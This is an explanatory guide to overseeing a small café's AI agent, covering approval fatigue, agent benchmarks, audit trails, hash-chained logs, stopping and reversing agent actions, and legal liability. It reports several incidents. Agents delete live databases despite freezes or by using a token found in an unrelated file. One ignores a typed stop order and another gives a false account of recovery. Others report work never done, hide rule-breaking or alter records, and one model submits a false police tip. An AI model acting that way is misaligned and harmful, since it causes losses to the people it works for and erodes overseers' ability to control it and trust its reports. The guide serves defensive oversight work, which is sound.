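Many users also turn off approval requests altogether. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a study Anthropic published in February 2026, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. The study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reposts, describes a steady accumulation of trust. It adds that Claude Code asked about every action by default,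 so some users may have been adjusting the product to their taste. Either way, the number of sessions measures familiarity with the tool, so an owner cannot tell from it how many errors went unnoticed.

### Whether fewer requests would help

These figures support the objection that approval becomes a formality. Such approval may even do harm, because the firm can point to a person who agreed and so believe it has a control. The usual reply is that people would pay attention if they got fewer, more important requests.

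Anthropic's data partly support this reply. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of requests for single actions. In the experiment, testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Even the fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so reducing the number of requests is not enough. People also reject plans because they want something different, so a rejection doesn't always mean they spotted a danger. Clearer requests might help more. A programmer can miss what a line of code does, but most owners would understand "sign a $5,400 contract with a company you have never used". Anthropic's experiment did not involve payments, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

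The reply is therefore right about what to remove. Hard caps and sampling can handle routine purchases, which might leave the café owner three or four decisions a week. The owner can test whether they are really checking those requests by copying Anthropic's method. Once a month, the deputy submits a false request, such as one to pay a known supplier at a new bank account, and the payment software is set never to pay it. If the owner approves the request, they learn that the café's approvals aren't working, without losing any money.

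### What record would justify a higher threshold

An owner who gets tired of approving $600 orders will want to raise the $500 limit, and may see a new model's test scores as a reason to do so. The test closest to running a firm is *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), in which an agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, while competitors improve and customers' tastes change. Its score is the cash left at the end.

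The researchers ran 16 models three times each. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. A fixed-rule program with no language model reached $15.8 million, but the researchers had chosen its settings by testing many combinations in the simulator, an advantage the models lacked.

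The differences between runs matter more to an owner than the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, at around day 190. An owner who saw only the successful run would have seen 500 days of good results from an agent that failed in two of its three runs. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also both did worse when Chen and colleagues ran them in a different harness, their makers' own coding software. A good record therefore applies to a particular model in a particular harness, and a firm that changes either should go back to the lower threshold for a while.

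Time horizons, another popular measure, don't count the rare failures that an owner needs to know about when deciding on a payment limit. The evaluator METR defines a time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with 50 per cent success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic had cited an earlier METR estimate, of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, to argue that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, which may be true of programming.

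CEO-Bench measures final cash, and METR measures finished tasks, most of them in software. Neither measures whether an agent stays within its authority, doubts a forged instruction or asks a person at the right moment.

Results from real trading are closer to what an owner needs, but profit is still a poor guide to how much authority to give. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) describes Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models ran 15 real online businesses that started with $1,000 each. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little and sold nothing. It also filed 21 requests for human help, although the test allowed none. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203. Gemini 4 Neon came last and twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.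 The profit table does not show that difference, which would matter a great deal to an owner. Success in simulation did not carry over to real trading either. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version of the winner, leads the simulated shop in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average balance of more than $15,000.

The café's own record is better evidence, if it counts the agent's proposals as they were before anyone corrected them. For each type of action, the owner needs the number of proposals, the number that someone refused or changed, and the number of errors found later in random checks. Even after 60 orders without an error, the true error rate could be as high as about 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 orders without an error, or more than a year at five orders a week, and the café will probably have changed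 models by then.

If a $700 order goes wrong 5 per cent of the time and the café loses the whole amount, the average loss is $35 an order. Catching even a quarter of the errors would save about $9 an order. That is more than five minutes of the owner's time costs, so approval is worth keeping. At a 1 per cent error rate, the average loss is $7 and approval is barely worth the owner's time.

This calculation assumes that future orders will resemble past ones, and a forger will try to break that assumption. A cautious owner might raise the limit from $500 to $750 for only three long-standing suppliers, and let it return to $500 after three months unless renewed. New payees and contracts should still need approval, because 300 correct orders for cups are no evidence of how the agent handles either.

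## Records of what the agent did and on whose authority

An owner who raises the agent's limits because of its good record needs to know that the record is complete. The owner also needs that record when something has gone wrong and nobody remembers making the decision.

### Tracing a cancelled contract

Suppose the café buys 40 pounds of coffee beans a week under a contract that fixes the price at $9 a pound for another 26 weeks. One morning in September the delivery doesn't come. The roaster forwards an email ending the contract, sent from the café's address at 2:14 a.m. on 1 September. Neither the owner nor the assistant manager remembers ordering the cancellation. Beans now cost $11 a pound, so it will cost the café $2,080 over the 26 weeks.

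To find out what happened, they need an audit trail with nine fields for each act.

| Field | Entry for the cancellation | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Monthly supplier review, started by the scheduler at 2:10 a.m. | Whether a person, a schedule or an incoming message started the run |
| Agent and model version | Purchasing agent, with the exact version of its model | Which other runs may contain the same kind of mistake |
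| Instructions and memory | Version codes for the policy file and the memory folder | Which rules and notes applied that night |
| Data read | Supplier file, with the note "Roaster: not needed after August" | Why the agent ended the contract |
| Tool call | Send email, with the recipient and full text | What the agent asked the software to do |
| Credential | The purchasing agent's own email login | Whether the agent or a person sent the email |
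| Approval | None required, under the owner's rule on unused services | Whether someone agreed and then forgot |
| Result | Email delivered, and roaster's confirmation at 9:05 a.m. | Whether the act took effect, and when |
| Cost | $0.30 in model fees, no exit fee | What the act cost and which budget paid for it |

The owner traces the cancellation backwards. The text in the tool call matches the forwarded email, and the credential belongs to the purchasing agent. The software did not require approval because the owner had let the agent end services that the café no longer used. The agent had relied on a note it wrote in the supplier file on 20 August. That note was based on an email from the assistant manager saying that the café could drop the roaster's decaf after August, but the agent had left out the word "decaf". So nobody ordered the cancellation, and the agent misapplied a permission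 that the owner had given.

If the log did not show what the agent had read, the owner could not tell whether the agent had misread an email or received a forged one. If the log did not record the memory version, the owner would have to rely on the current supplier file, which the agent may have changed since then. If everyone shared one email login and the log left out the credential, the assistant manager might be blamed.

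A blank approval field could mean that no rule required approval, or that someone approved and the software failed to save it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that claims a person approves its agent's external emails, but has lost the server log that should contain the approval for one of them. Zhao classes that email as undecidable rather than unapproved, because the approval may have existed. When no approval is needed, the café's software should therefore write "none required" and name the rule, so that a blank always means a fault in the record.

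*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends linking entries by recording the source of everything the agent reads and writes to memory. An auditor can then follow a forbidden action back through a memory entry to the email or web page that prompted it. With a separate list of the rules in force, the auditor can also check whether compaction dropped one.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

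If the owner asked the agent why it cancelled the contract, it would probably answer that the café no longer needed the beans, as its note implies. Even the reasoning the model wrote at the time can be incomplete.

To test whether a model reports what influenced it, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three models acknowledged the hints in 93 to 98 per cent of their reasoning traces but in only 0 to 5 per cent of their answers. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword counts. The study's overall results also depended on the scoring method: one automated judge rated about 70 per cent of the reasoning as faithful, and another about 83 per cent. A firm therefore has reason to save the agent's reasoning where the provider supplies it, because the final message may leave out what influenced the agent.

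*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested small and medium-sized models on multiple-choice questions, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. But the café's owner needs to know which email changed the agent's decision, and can't learn that from an explanation that leaves out the email, even if everything in it is true.

Models can also be wrong about their own situation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. This may have been an honest report of its belief, but anyone who relied on it would have misunderstood what the model was doing.

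Deliberate concealment appears to be much rarer than error. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, says that early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it in under 0.001 per cent of interactions. At that rate, an agent with 50 interactions a day would do this less than once in five years, though a café's agent may behave differently. Anthropic's case studies do include agents altering records and mislabelling a transcript. Most firms are more likely to face an agent that reports work it never did, as HurumoAI's agents did with their user tests.

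### Records from outside the agent's software

The harness's log is more reliable than the agent's account because ordinary software writes it, but it can also leave things out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one company's model were missing tool calls, and nothing in them would have shown a reader that calls were missing.

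People and AI models often miss alterations to records, even when asked to look for them. In one study, researchers made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to judge whether each record had been altered. The model that best separated altered records from originals flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals.

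Comparing two separately written records worked far better. Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the harness, covering every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. Software then checked each record against the other to find what the harness had left out, added or changed. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks were all programming jobs of seven minutes or less, so results for a business agent that runs for months could be worse.

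A café already has outside records to check the agent's log against. The bank lists its payments, the email provider lists its sent messages, and the roaster has its own copy of the cancellation. The reviewer can check the bank statement and the log against each other, as bookkeepers do when they reconcile accounts. A payment that appears only on the statement was not logged, and one that appears only in the log either never left the account or has not cleared yet. The café also needs to compare its sent emails with the log, because an email can end a contract without moving any money.

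The agent must not be able to edit these outside records. If it can delete messages from its sent folder, the reviewer needs the email provider's administrative log instead. The owner should download bank statements directly rather than ask the agent for them.

Neither the bank nor the roaster knows what the agent read before it acted. The model's provider may have a copy, because it receives the text for every call. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside log exactly. Providers differ in what they keep and for how long, so the café should check before it relies on them. The café could also have a developer send the model traffic through a separate program that saves a copy. The researchers' version took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each format of record.

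### How a hash chain exposes later changes

Someone may also alter the log after the event. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing even one character of the text gives a different code, and in practice nobody can find another text with the same code. A hash chain uses this property to link the entries in a log:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the code for that entry. Each code therefore depends on its entry and on the previous code. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that uses the standard hash function SHA-256 and, for the first entry, the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous code. A checking program recomputes the codes in order and reports the first mismatch.

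Say the café's log has 60 entries and the cancellation is number 41. If someone changes its approval field from "none required" to "owner", the entry no longer matches h(41). If they replace h(41) as well, entry 42 no longer matches h(42), which depends on the old h(41). To hide the change, they have to recompute all 20 codes from h(41) to h(60).

A program that can edit the whole file can rewrite the chain in an instant. The owner therefore needs a copy of the latest code, h(60), somewhere the agent can't reach. A rewritten chain would end in a different code, so comparing it with the copy would reveal the change. If someone deleted the last three entries, the remaining 57 would still form a valid chain, and only the stored code would show that entries were missing.

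*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate computer, suggests keeping the code in a public log or in storage that blocks later changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) periodically records the code on a blockchain. A simpler method is enough for a café, such as having the logging software email the code to the café's accountant every night. Entries made since the last email could still be changed without detection.

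A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, or whether every act has an entry. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain and then made the harness keep false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but an outside log revealed the false record each time.

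Zhao proves that no check of the agent's log alone can solve this problem. A log showing two approved emails could come from a month in which the agent sent only those two, or from one in which it also sent an unapproved email and did not log it. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, so they can never correctly confirm that a person approved every email. Disproving the claim is easier, because one unapproved email is enough if the record of approvals is complete.

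Paperclip, the orchestration system, is advertised as having an "immutable audit log". A buyer should ask what stops the server's administrator from changing it, and who else keeps a record of the same acts. Delaware's draft law for companies managed by an AI agent would require them to keep signed records, but a signature only identifies who signed an entry and doesn't show whether other entries are missing.

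### Acts done in the founder's name

In the case of the cancelled contract, the agent's separate login showed who had sent the email. Some products let the agent use the founder's account instead. Open Executive, an AI agent sold as a company's "AI leader", can write from the user's inbox or act in its own name, and it labels its actions "As you" or "As me" accordingly. The sample report on its website labels a request for staff to follow up failed payments "As me" and the approval of a marketing campaign "as you".

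These labels help the owner review the agent's work. If the cancellation were labeled "As you", the owner would know that the agent had sent it, but the roaster would not. The product writes the label itself, and if the label is wrong, the email provider's record may not show who sent the message because the agent and the owner use the same account.

In Zhao's invented case, the firm's mail server shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The firm can't tell which unless another record, such as one identifying the program that connected to the mail server, shows who sent it.

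An approval the agent gives "as you" is more serious than an email sent that way, because the agent may be approving its own work. Open Executive lets users choose which actions need their consent, so an owner may have delegated such approvals in advance. Even then, the log should record the approval as the agent's act under standing authority, so that the owner's name does not appear beside decisions the owner never saw.

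The log should therefore record separately the name the recipient saw, who carried out the act, and whose permission covered it. For the cancellation, these would be the café, the purchasing agent, and the owner, whose rule on unused services permitted it.

Temporary agents make it harder to trace an action to whoever authorised it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who accepts an AI's offer to speed up a home internet connection. The AI starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI asks why the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection. The paper uses the term "thin" identification for tying each AI action to a human principal. In a café, this means every temporary agent's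 log entries must name the run that started it, and the firm must keep those entries after the agent has gone.

### A false police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 used a public form to send Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The instructions barred it from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not bar it from submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page did not describe a suspect.

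Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police then found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam, and called the delay "unacceptable". Both organisations had held a record of the tip since July without knowing it.

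The tip never reached an investigator, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. A 72-day delay could be expensive for a small firm. If the café had taken that long to notice the cancellation, it would have paid more than $800 extra for beans by then.

Anthropic has far too many transcripts for people to read them all, and it has also made a mistake in choosing which ones to search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company first looked for security incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, with help from an AI agent. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained an incident from January.

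Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incidents as serious as the first four. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip. A search for break-ins may well miss a false statement on a public form, so finding nothing is evidence only about the kind of act the search was designed to find.

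Anthropic has also built a real-time monitor, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A small firm can similarly set immediate alerts for a few serious acts and check the rest on a schedule.

### A review routine for a small firm

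For the five-person café, the routine might look like this.

| When | What the reviewer does | Time each month |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Reads alerts about cancellations, new contracts, changed bank details and gaps in the log | 1.5 hours |
| Every week | Matches the bank statement and sent email with the log, in both directions | 2 hours |
| Every month | Traces one randomly chosen act through all nine fields and checks the hash chain against the accountant's copy | 1 hour |

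At $50 an hour, these 4.5 hours would cost $225 a month. The times are rough estimates, based on three minutes a day and half an hour a week, and the café should replace them with its own figures after a month or two. Software can do much of the matching and show the reviewer only the differences. That software, not the agent, should also send the alerts.

Ideally the reviewer is someone who does not direct the agent's work, such as the bookkeeper. A solo founder could do the daily check and pay an outside bookkeeper for the monthly one. The reviewer should briefly record the date, their name and what they opened, so that others can tell the review took place. The owner can test the routine by sending a harmless email from the agent's account without logging it. The email should turn up in the next weekly match.

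These records need little storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a figure of 512 bytes per event for a hash-chained log, so 200 events a day would take up about 37 megabytes a year. Saving the full text sent to the model, at 50 calls a day and roughly 400 kilobytes per call, would add about 7 gigabytes a year for the café, which still fits on an ordinary phone.

Privacy is harder to manage because the saved text will include customers' messages, employees' reasons for missing shifts and perhaps payroll details. The café should tell staff what the log contains, let only the owner and the reviewer open the full text, and delete it after a set period. Data-protection law may require deletion sooner than the owner would like.

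In *aiAuthZ*, the hash chain covers a hash of each private text rather than the text itself, so the software can erase the text without breaking the chain. The log also records the erasure. The café could still prove that the agent had read a message and then cancelled the contract, but nobody could find out that the message was only about decaf. The café might therefore keep messages that led to a contract or cancellation until a dispute over it is unlikely, and delete routine customer messages after 90 days.

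## Stopping the agent, reversing its actions and working without it

When a review of the log turns up a mistake, the owner has to stop the agent from repeating it and then undo what it did. An "off" button may provide only one of the four separate powers this takes: pausing new runs, halting a run in progress, revoking credentials and reversing completed acts.

### Pausing, halting, revoking and reversing

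| Power | Who can use it, and from where | How soon it works | What continues anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause new runs | Anyone with a login to the scheduler or dashboard | Before the next run | The run in progress |
| Halt a run | Someone who can reach the computer or server that runs the harness | Seconds after that person gets there | Other agents it has started, and jobs at outside services |
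| Revoke credentials | The administrator of each service, or the cardholder through the bank's app | At once at some services, later at others | Scheduled payments, and access through any other key |
| Reverse completed acts | The account holder, often with help from a bank, a host or the other party | Minutes to weeks, or never | Whatever people did in the meantime because of the act |

A pause has to cover every trigger, including the schedule, incoming email and messages from other programs. OpenClaw's scheduled jobs persist through a restart, so restarting the computer does not pause the agent.

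To halt a run, someone has to end the program that calls the model. Typing "stop" in the chat only gives the model more text to interpret. Summer Yue's messages, for example, did not stop the agent that was deleting her email. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a similar case from December 2025, in which a user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands.

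A halt, like a crash, can come after the agent has made a payment but before it has recorded the payment, so someone has to check the bank account before anyone orders again. Other agents that it started may be running as separate programs, so the harness needs a list of them to end them all together.

Revoking the agent's credential takes effect immediately if the service checks on every request that the credential is still valid. Other services accept a short-lived credential until it expires, even after it has been revoked. Revocation also does not cancel instructions that a service has already accepted. If the agent scheduled a payment of $450 for the first of each month, the bank will keep sending it until someone cancels the recurring payment.

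It is safer to halt the agent's run before revoking its credentials, because an agent whose login stops working may look for another. If money is leaving the account and the owner has only a phone, freezing the card comes first.

A person may not have time to stop the agent. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An owner who took a minute to notice and end the program would have saved fewer than half of them. Stopping the agent helps during a long series of acts, such as emailing 3,000 customers, but not against a single destructive command, which the firm has to block beforehand or reverse afterwards.

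### The database Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent had direct access to the live data. Lemkin's team had not realised that the version they were testing and the live version shared a database.

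The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database because the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack reports that Replit had already stated in its introductory guide that a rollback covers database changes.

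Lemkin called the statement a lie, but it may have been a guess, since SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Either way, an owner who believed the agent might have abandoned recoverable data or started rebuilding the database by hand. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. A firm should write down its restore procedure in advance and ask the hosting company, not the agent, what data it can recover.

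Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "Unacceptable". Within 72 hours he announced several changes, which SaaStr lists:

- Replit would give each app separate development and live databases, and restrict the agent to the development one by default.
- Users would be able to restore an earlier state with one click.
- The agent would have to consult Replit's documentation, so that it could give correct advice about recovery.
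- A planning mode would let users discuss changes with the agent without it making any.

Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Replit now creates a separate live database when a user publishes an app. The freeze was harder to fix. Lemkin could reverse the agent's work but could not reliably pause it. On 20 July he wrote that users had no way to enforce a freeze, and reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce one either.

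### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of its systems used for testing. When a login did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

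Jer Crane, the founder, had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete storage. In nine seconds, one request deleted the live database and the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the missing data.

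Railway recovered the data within five days. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps off-site backups in case of disaster. Crane writes that every Railway token carried full powers, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Either way, the owner did not know what the token allowed.

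Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped, a 48-hour window to undo the deletion of a volume, but it covered only deletions made on its website. Agents mostly use the API, the route for programs, where deletions were immediate and permanent. A Railway employee explained this difference in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to API deletions and now delays the deletion of backups too.

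Other firms can't count on the same rescue. A children's science education business that accidentally erased its own database later had to press Railway for the same check of its disaster backups (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistakenly treated a live database as a test one, and backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*).

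An agent that has made a mistake is a poor choice to repair it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and, while trying to undo its error, deleted everything in the directory. A person should stop the run, then carry out the restoration or at least check each step.

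### Which acts need approval beforehand

In practice, a firm can reverse an agent's action only if someone notices it in time. A 48-hour undo period that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a firm that reviews its log on Mondays would miss the deadline unless it also had an alert.

Backups expire too. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to Railway's *Backups*. Suppose the café's agent corrupts the supplier records and nobody notices for 72 days, the time Anthropic took to find its model's false police tip. Only a monthly backup could then be old enough to help, and because these are taken 30 days apart, the chance that one from before the error still existed would be only a little better than even.

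The café's acts can be sorted by what it could do afterwards.

| Act | Can the café undo it? | What remains afterwards | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the supplier file | Yes, from version history | Orders based on the wrong entry | Random checks |
| Order stock from a known supplier | Usually, until dispatch | Staff time | Hard cap and random checks |
| Pay by card | Perhaps, through a refund or dispute | Weeks without the money | Hard cap, and approval for new payees |
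| Transfer money to a new account | Often not, once the recipient has moved it | Most or all of the loss | Approval |
| Delete a database | Only from a backup that the agent cannot delete | Gaps since the last backup | Approval and a delay |
| Sign a contract | Only under its terms or by agreement | Exit fees | Approval |
| Dismiss an employee | The café can offer the job back, but the employee may refuse | Lost trust, and perhaps a legal claim | A person decides |
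| Disclose confidential information | No | The recipient still knows it | Approval, or no access to the information |

The café should require approval for an act when both of these are true: it could not expect to notice and undo the act in time, and the possible loss is more than the owner would accept. Nobody can unsend an email that confirms Tuesday's delivery, but requiring approval for every such email would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A dispute over a $30 card payment can wait for the weekly review, but a $5,400 contract with no cancellation period needs approval before the agent agrees to it.

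Some actions remove the means of reversing others, such as deleting backups or logs, changing an account's recovery address, or removing the owner's login. The agent should not be able to take these actions even with the owner's approval, because an owner asked to approve deleting a "staging volume" might well agree without knowing that this would also delete the backups.

A delay can sometimes replace an approval. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Waiting 48 hours before a deletion does the café almost no harm, since it rarely needs data to disappear at once, but the same wait on a milk order would leave it without milk.

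### When the owner cannot afford to stop the agent

Suppose the agent has ordered the café's stock, drawn up the rota and answered customers for a year, and the assistant manager who used to do this work has left. The owner can switch the agent off in a moment, but then someone has to find out which supplier needs an order by noon, who is working on Saturday and what the agent promised a customer yesterday.

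The more a day without the agent costs, the slower the owner will be to use the override. Say a day without it costs $300 in extra work and lost sales, and a serious fault left running for a day would cost $2,000, the daily spending cap. Stopping the agent on suspicion is then worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 300/2,000, or 15 per cent. If practised staff could get through the day at a cost of $80, the threshold would fall to 4 per cent, and the owner would use the same formal power much sooner.

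A firm can also lose access to a model for reasons outside its control. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It did so within hours, according to Rozenshtein's Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

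Anthropic's other models kept working when Fable 5 was switched off. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that sessions in progress began to fail and that new requests "quietly fell back" to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A silent substitution could be more dangerous than an outage, because the older model would spend money under limits the firm had set for Fable 5. The harness should stop when the model changes, or switch to lower limits and alert the owner.

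The restored service also differed slightly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company added a filter that flags harmless coding requests more often than before and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 was withdrawn after only three days, so few small firms can have depended on it. The episode is good evidence that access can end quickly, but little can be learned from it about how a dependent firm would cope. Firms will also find it hard to predict another withdrawal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also on Lawfare, reports that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models in October, so it was unclear which models the framework covers.

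A vendor can also cut off a single customer. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at one company, and the only way to appeal was an online form. Service was later restored, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive, according to Tom's Hardware. NDTV reports that the company's technology chief told followers that staff had lost their integrations, skills (saved instructions for the model) and conversation histories. A firm that kept its procedures only in those places would have lost them along with the agent.

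Planned model retirements cause less trouble when someone at the firm reads the notices. According to Claude Marketplaces (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 stopped accepting requests on 15 June 2026, and software still set to use them received errors.

An account with a second vendor is a partial remedy. The café's text files would work with another model, though that model might interpret them differently. If the second vendor fails too, or if the problem is in the files, people will have to do the work.

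### A test of the override

The café can find out whether its override works by practising on a quiet weekday. The owner pauses the agent, ends any run in progress and revokes one of its logins, then checks the service's own records to confirm that the agent did nothing more. Staff place the orders, draw up the rota and answer customers for the rest of the day. They write down every question that only the agent could have answered, such as which supplier accepts changes after noon, because those answers are missing from the written procedures.

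Without the agent, staff should work from the exported manual and supplier list, which the café should store outside the agent's account. The export should also include open orders, promises to customers and scheduled payments. The best person to test these documents is someone who did not write them, because the author will fill in gaps from memory without noticing.

The restoration test needs more care because it can destroy data. When a user restores an ordinary volume backup, Railway removes any newer backups. Replit keeps the data that a restored backup replaces, but the user needs its support staff's help to recover it. Restoring a copy beside the live system is safer. Railway's point-in-time recovery does this by creating a new service. The tester can then look for a known record, such as the last sale of the previous day, and note how long the restoration took. At least one backup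 should be kept with a different company, under a login that the agent has never had.

A second person should carry out part of the test while the owner is unreachable. This deputy needs their own credentials to pause the agent, end a run, freeze the card and start a restoration, but does not need permission to spend. A solo founder could ask an accountant or a trusted friend to be the deputy. If the only way into the account is a code sent to the founder's phone, the deputy will discover this during the test rather than when the founder is in hospital.

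The extra work in the first test might take six hours, the restoration two, and the deputy's exercise and the export check an hour each. At $50 an hour, the ten hours cost $500, or $1,000 a year if the café does all of this every six months. The café should also repeat the restoration test after changing its host or software.

The owner adopted the agent to save time, so these costs have to be subtracted from the value of the time saved. If the agent saves ten hours a week, that time is worth $26,000 a year at the same rate. The override tests and the $225 monthly review of records would cost $3,700 a year, about a seventh of that. If the agent saves only two hours a week, the time is worth $5,200 a year, and the tests and reviews would cost most of that. In that case, the café would probably do better to let the agent prepare orders and have a person send them.

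## Who answers for the agent's acts under existing law

Overriding an AI agent cannot take back an email that has already misled a customer, or cancel a contract that has no cancellation period. Because the agent is not a legal person, anyone who wants compensation has to connect its act to a company or an individual.

The café will usually answer for its agent's acts. If the owner has formed a corporation or a limited liability company (LLC), the company pays and the owner's savings are normally safe. Otherwise, the owner's savings are at risk too.

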